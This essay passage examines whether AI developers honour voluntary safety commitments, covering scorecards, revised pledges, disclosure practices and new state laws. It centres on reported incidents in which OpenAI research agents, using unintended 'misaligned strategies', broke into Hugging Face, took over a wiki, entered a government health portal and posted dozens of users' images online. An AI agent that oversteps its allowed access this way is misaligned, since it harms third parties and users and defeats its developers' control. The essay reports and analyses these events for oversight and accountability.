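People have less need to infer a company's safety conduct from how it handles data if they can look at its safety record directly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to score that record. It covers 16 companies that agreed to eight commitments; the first companies signed in 2023. The companies earned a little over half the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

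The researchers could score only what companies had made public. A zero for security therefore means a company had published no evidence of keeping the commitment, though it may still have guarded its weights well. This supports the first step of the argument, since even specialists with a detailed scoring guide could not tell whether most companies had kept this commitment.

OpenAI's top score fits less well with the idea that one trait explains all of a company's conduct, because most of the Canadian regulators found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before training on chats. But the scoring favours companies that publish a lot, and one company is too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

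Some individual commitments are easier to judge:

- In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. People familiar with the team told reporters in May 2024 that it had never received anything like that share, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting its commitments.
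- xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would have a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August.

Outsiders could catch the delays at Google and xAI because the missing documents were supposed to be public, but they needed information from insiders to learn about OpenAI's computing power. A list like this probably understates how often developers break commitments that outsiders can't observe, though it also omits the many commitments they keep without attracting attention.

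Developers can also rewrite a commitment before it binds them, much as companies rewrite their privacy terms. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Both companies made the changes publicly, which is much better than secretly breaking a promise, and had written the original versions when they knew less about the risks. Still, people should give less weight to a promise that the developer can withdraw when it becomes difficult to keep. The FTC had a reason to hold Gateway Learning to its old privacy terms because customers had already handed over their data under them, but the public has no similar claim on a safety framework that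 it has only read.

### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research environment had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The failure involved both user data and the company's control of its models. OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' past activity since July, when it announced that some of them had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, calls the posting of the images the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

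OpenAI has so far counted 53 instances of the agents sending users' images to outside services. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), it was unclear whether this meant 53 images or 53 users, some of whom might have uploaded several. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), which summarizes the company's update, reports that the vast majority of the data the agents sent to outside services did not come from users.

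#### Why OpenAI had the images

The agents had the images because OpenAI had put them in the data it uses to train and evaluate models. The company relies on anonymised user data for part of its training, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Users had uploaded the images to get something from ChatGPT, so keeping them for training was a secondary use.

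OpenAI unlinks and filters user data before training. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company can't link the leaked images back to accounts. But three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data may still contain personal details. This is plausible for pictures, since a photograph can show a face even without a name attached. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people or were made by AI.

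#### What the users had agreed to

The Brussels Times writes that the users "had agreed" to let OpenAI train on their data, while Mills writes that they "had not opted out". Mills's wording is more accurate because OpenAI's training setting is on by default for consumers. Some of the 53 may have left it on deliberately, but others may never have known about it. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless an administrator opts in, so employers again had better protection than consumers.

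ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, summarises OpenAI's US privacy policy of 10 September 2026 as allowing training on uploaded images unless the user opts out. That version took effect two weeks before the disclosure, so an earlier version may have applied when people uploaded the pictures.

Permission to train on users' images did not cover posting them online. ICTjournal's *Des agents d'OpenAI publient en ligne des images d'utilisateurs* (2026) cites TechCrunch's observation that OpenAI's privacy policy does not list this use. OpenAI agreed that the posting was wrong: "This is not an appropriate use of this data." The posting was therefore an accident, not another hidden purpose, but it was possible only because OpenAI had kept the pictures for training. Users who had opted out were not affected, which gives people a more concrete reason to opt out than most could have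 imagined when they first saw the setting.

#### When users were told

OpenAI disclosed the leak on 25 September, on its page of updates about its review. Mills credits Reuters with reporting it first. OpenAI would not say when the agents posted the images, only that it was before the company introduced new safeguards following the Hugging Face break-in, so outsiders can't tell how long the images were online before anyone heard about them.

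OpenAI has probably not contacted the affected users. Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) reports that the company can't identify or directly warn them because it had separated the images from user accounts. Someone whose picture leaked would have to read the news and guess that theirs was among them. OpenAI could have sent a general notice to every user whose settings had allowed training, but this would have alarmed millions of people over 53 instances.

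By late September the hosting companies had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest taken down. The links were not publicly listed, but ICTjournal notes that people can still find such links.

#### What the leak says about OpenAI's promises

In trust research terms, the posting was mainly a failure of ability, because OpenAI did not want its agents to publish the pictures but failed to stop them. The posting therefore doesn't fully fit the four-step argument, which starts with a company choosing to deceive.

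In another respect, the leak bears on safety more directly than a hidden use would. When a photo app secretly trains on family albums, people have to guess from the company's character how it would handle a dangerous model. Here OpenAI failed to control AI agents, and many safety commitments are about that kind of control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the Hugging Face break-in to models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning methods that their developers did not intend. An observer can reasonably lose some confidence in OpenAI's ability to contain its models without judging its honesty. The reply about different teams is also weaker here, because the user data was inside the environment that OpenAI had failed to secure.

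The way the company disclosed the leak is evidence about its honesty. Suppose that 10% of keepers and 10% of other developers have a leak like this, and that keepers report it themselves 80% of the time and others 30%. An audience that starts out 60% sure that a developer is a keeper should become 80% sure if the developer reports its own leak, but only 30% sure if somebody else exposes it. Bad news can therefore make a company more credible if the company reports it itself and dishonest companies would usually have kept quiet.

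OpenAI's conduct falls between these cases. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Nine days later it disclosed the images and acknowledged that they should not have been online. After the Hugging Face break-in it also paused one kind of training on new models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Such delays set a company back against its rivals, so they are better evidence than a statement of principles, although OpenAI also had a commercial interest in preventing another break-in.

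Other evidence is less favourable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over a German wiki site, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees alleged that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had applied pressure, which does not fully address the allegation about executives. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI learned in August that its agents had entered a government health data portal, but reported it only on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. Two people familiar with the company's investigation described it to Reuters as locked down and shaped by lawyers.

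The wiki and Australian cases came before the new disclosure framework, so OpenAI may have improved. The images were an early test of the framework, and OpenAI did reasonably well at admitting the problem but badly at saying when it happened. This record is a stronger reason to doubt OpenAI's control of its agents than to draw a firm conclusion about its honesty.

### Safety work that needs user data

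Developers sometimes keep data to fulfil a safety commitment. A company that promises to stop people from using its chatbot to plan attacks has to scan conversations and keep some of them long enough to investigate. Anthropic's exception for flagged chats, which applies even to users who have switched training off, is an example. People who treated all retention as a bad sign would trust a developer less for keeping its safety commitment.

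The conflict is clearest where a company has promised to keep nothing. Some of OpenAI's business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store what they send. It makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent abuse. Few people would object to this exception, and OpenAI mentions it in a footnote to its announcement. But "zero" is not literally true, and a customer who learned about the exception from a news story might feel misled.

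OpenAI has also been developing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to strengthen its safeguards while customers keep control of their information. If it works as intended, it will show that engineering can resolve some of the apparent conflict between privacy and safety. The company planned to begin introducing the system in September 2026, along with a technical paper that should let specialists judge how much data the safety checks need.

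Training models to behave safely is a weaker reason for keeping ordinary chats. OpenAI says it trains on human feedback from its own trainers and employees, people it asks to attack its models, and users whose settings allow it. A developer could do a good deal of safety training without the users' feedback. Users' chats also make the product more useful and more profitable, so a company that cites safety as its reason for keeping all of them is claiming too much.

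An outsider can partly tell whether a developer is really keeping data for safety from how it limits the data's use. Data kept for safety should go to the people who do safety work, for a stated period, and stay out of general product training. If the developer also uses the same chats to improve the model's writing and coding, safety is at most one of its reasons for keeping them. A developer that uses safety as an excuse for commercial reuse also damages its safety commitments more than one that admits it wants the data for its product, because fewer people will believe it the next time it cites safety.

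### Laws that bind some commitments

People have less need to judge a developer's character if the law punishes the developer for breaking a promise. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is following its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California can therefore fine a developer for its first such statement, while the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation in most cases of broken privacy promises.

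New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

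Adapting the numerical example gives an estimate of what such laws might do. Suppose fines and audits lead 80% of unreliable developers to honour the safety promise, up from 40%. The promise's credibility would then fall from 89% to 83% when a hidden use of data is revealed, a drop of about 6 points compared with 22 without the law. The audience would still think much less of the developer, but the promise's credibility would depend less on whether the developer is reliable.

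The laws may not have that much effect. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the New York law covers, and it would be trivial for the largest. An official finding that a company lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine. Developers also write their own frameworks and can revise them, although in California they must publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days.

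As with privacy policies, a law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. SB 53 reduces this incentive by listing subjects that every framework must cover, such as how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and secures its model weights. But a developer can cover a subject in vague terms, and a promise to take "appropriate" precautions is hard to audit.

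Many commitments also fall outside a framework, including pledges about how much computing power will go to safety research. The laws target catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass its safety audit in Illinois while breaking its promises about chats. Until the audits begin, outsiders will still have to rely on developers' word for much of this.

### When distrust helps and when it misleads

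Distrust is useful when it leads someone to check. Since the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all searched for similar behaviour by their own agents and reported finding it. Reporters who did not assume OpenAI's account was complete uncovered the wiki incident. In each case, suspicion led to a search that could have found nothing, so the result was informative.

A general belief that all AI companies lie is much less useful. People who hold it treat a developer that reports its own leak the same as one that hides it, which removes the reward for reporting. The philosopher Onora O'Neill similarly argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that the aim should be to place trust well, in people and institutions that deserve it, rather than simply to have more of it. Someone who distrusts every developer equally will also make mistakes, by doubting the ones that deserve trust.

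Some of these mistakes could be dangerous, because developers issue warnings as well as reassurances. Suppose the voice-notes customer has learned that a chatbot company lied to her about training. She is right to want more evidence when the company announces that its new model is safe. But she may also dismiss its warning that criminals can now copy a relative's voice from a few seconds of audio, because she takes it as advertising for the company's technology. She may then send money to a caller who sounds like her sister.

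In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. The company released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. People who remember such episodes have some reason to discount later warnings.

Research on weather suggests that this kind of discounting can lead to deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study concerns mistaken warnings, not warnings from somebody who had been dishonest about something else, so it is evidence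 that discounting warnings is dangerous in general, but not that doubts about data lead people to do it.

People can avoid much of this danger by asking what a company gains from a statement. A developer benefits from calling its product safe, so its record of honesty matters a great deal for that claim. It gains much less from admitting that its agents leaked users' pictures, so even a person who thinks poorly of OpenAI can believe that admission. Warnings about a model's power are harder to judge, since they can both frighten regulators and impress investors. They are more credible if the developer also acts on them at its own expense, such as by delaying a release, or if someone with no stake in the company has tested the model and agrees.
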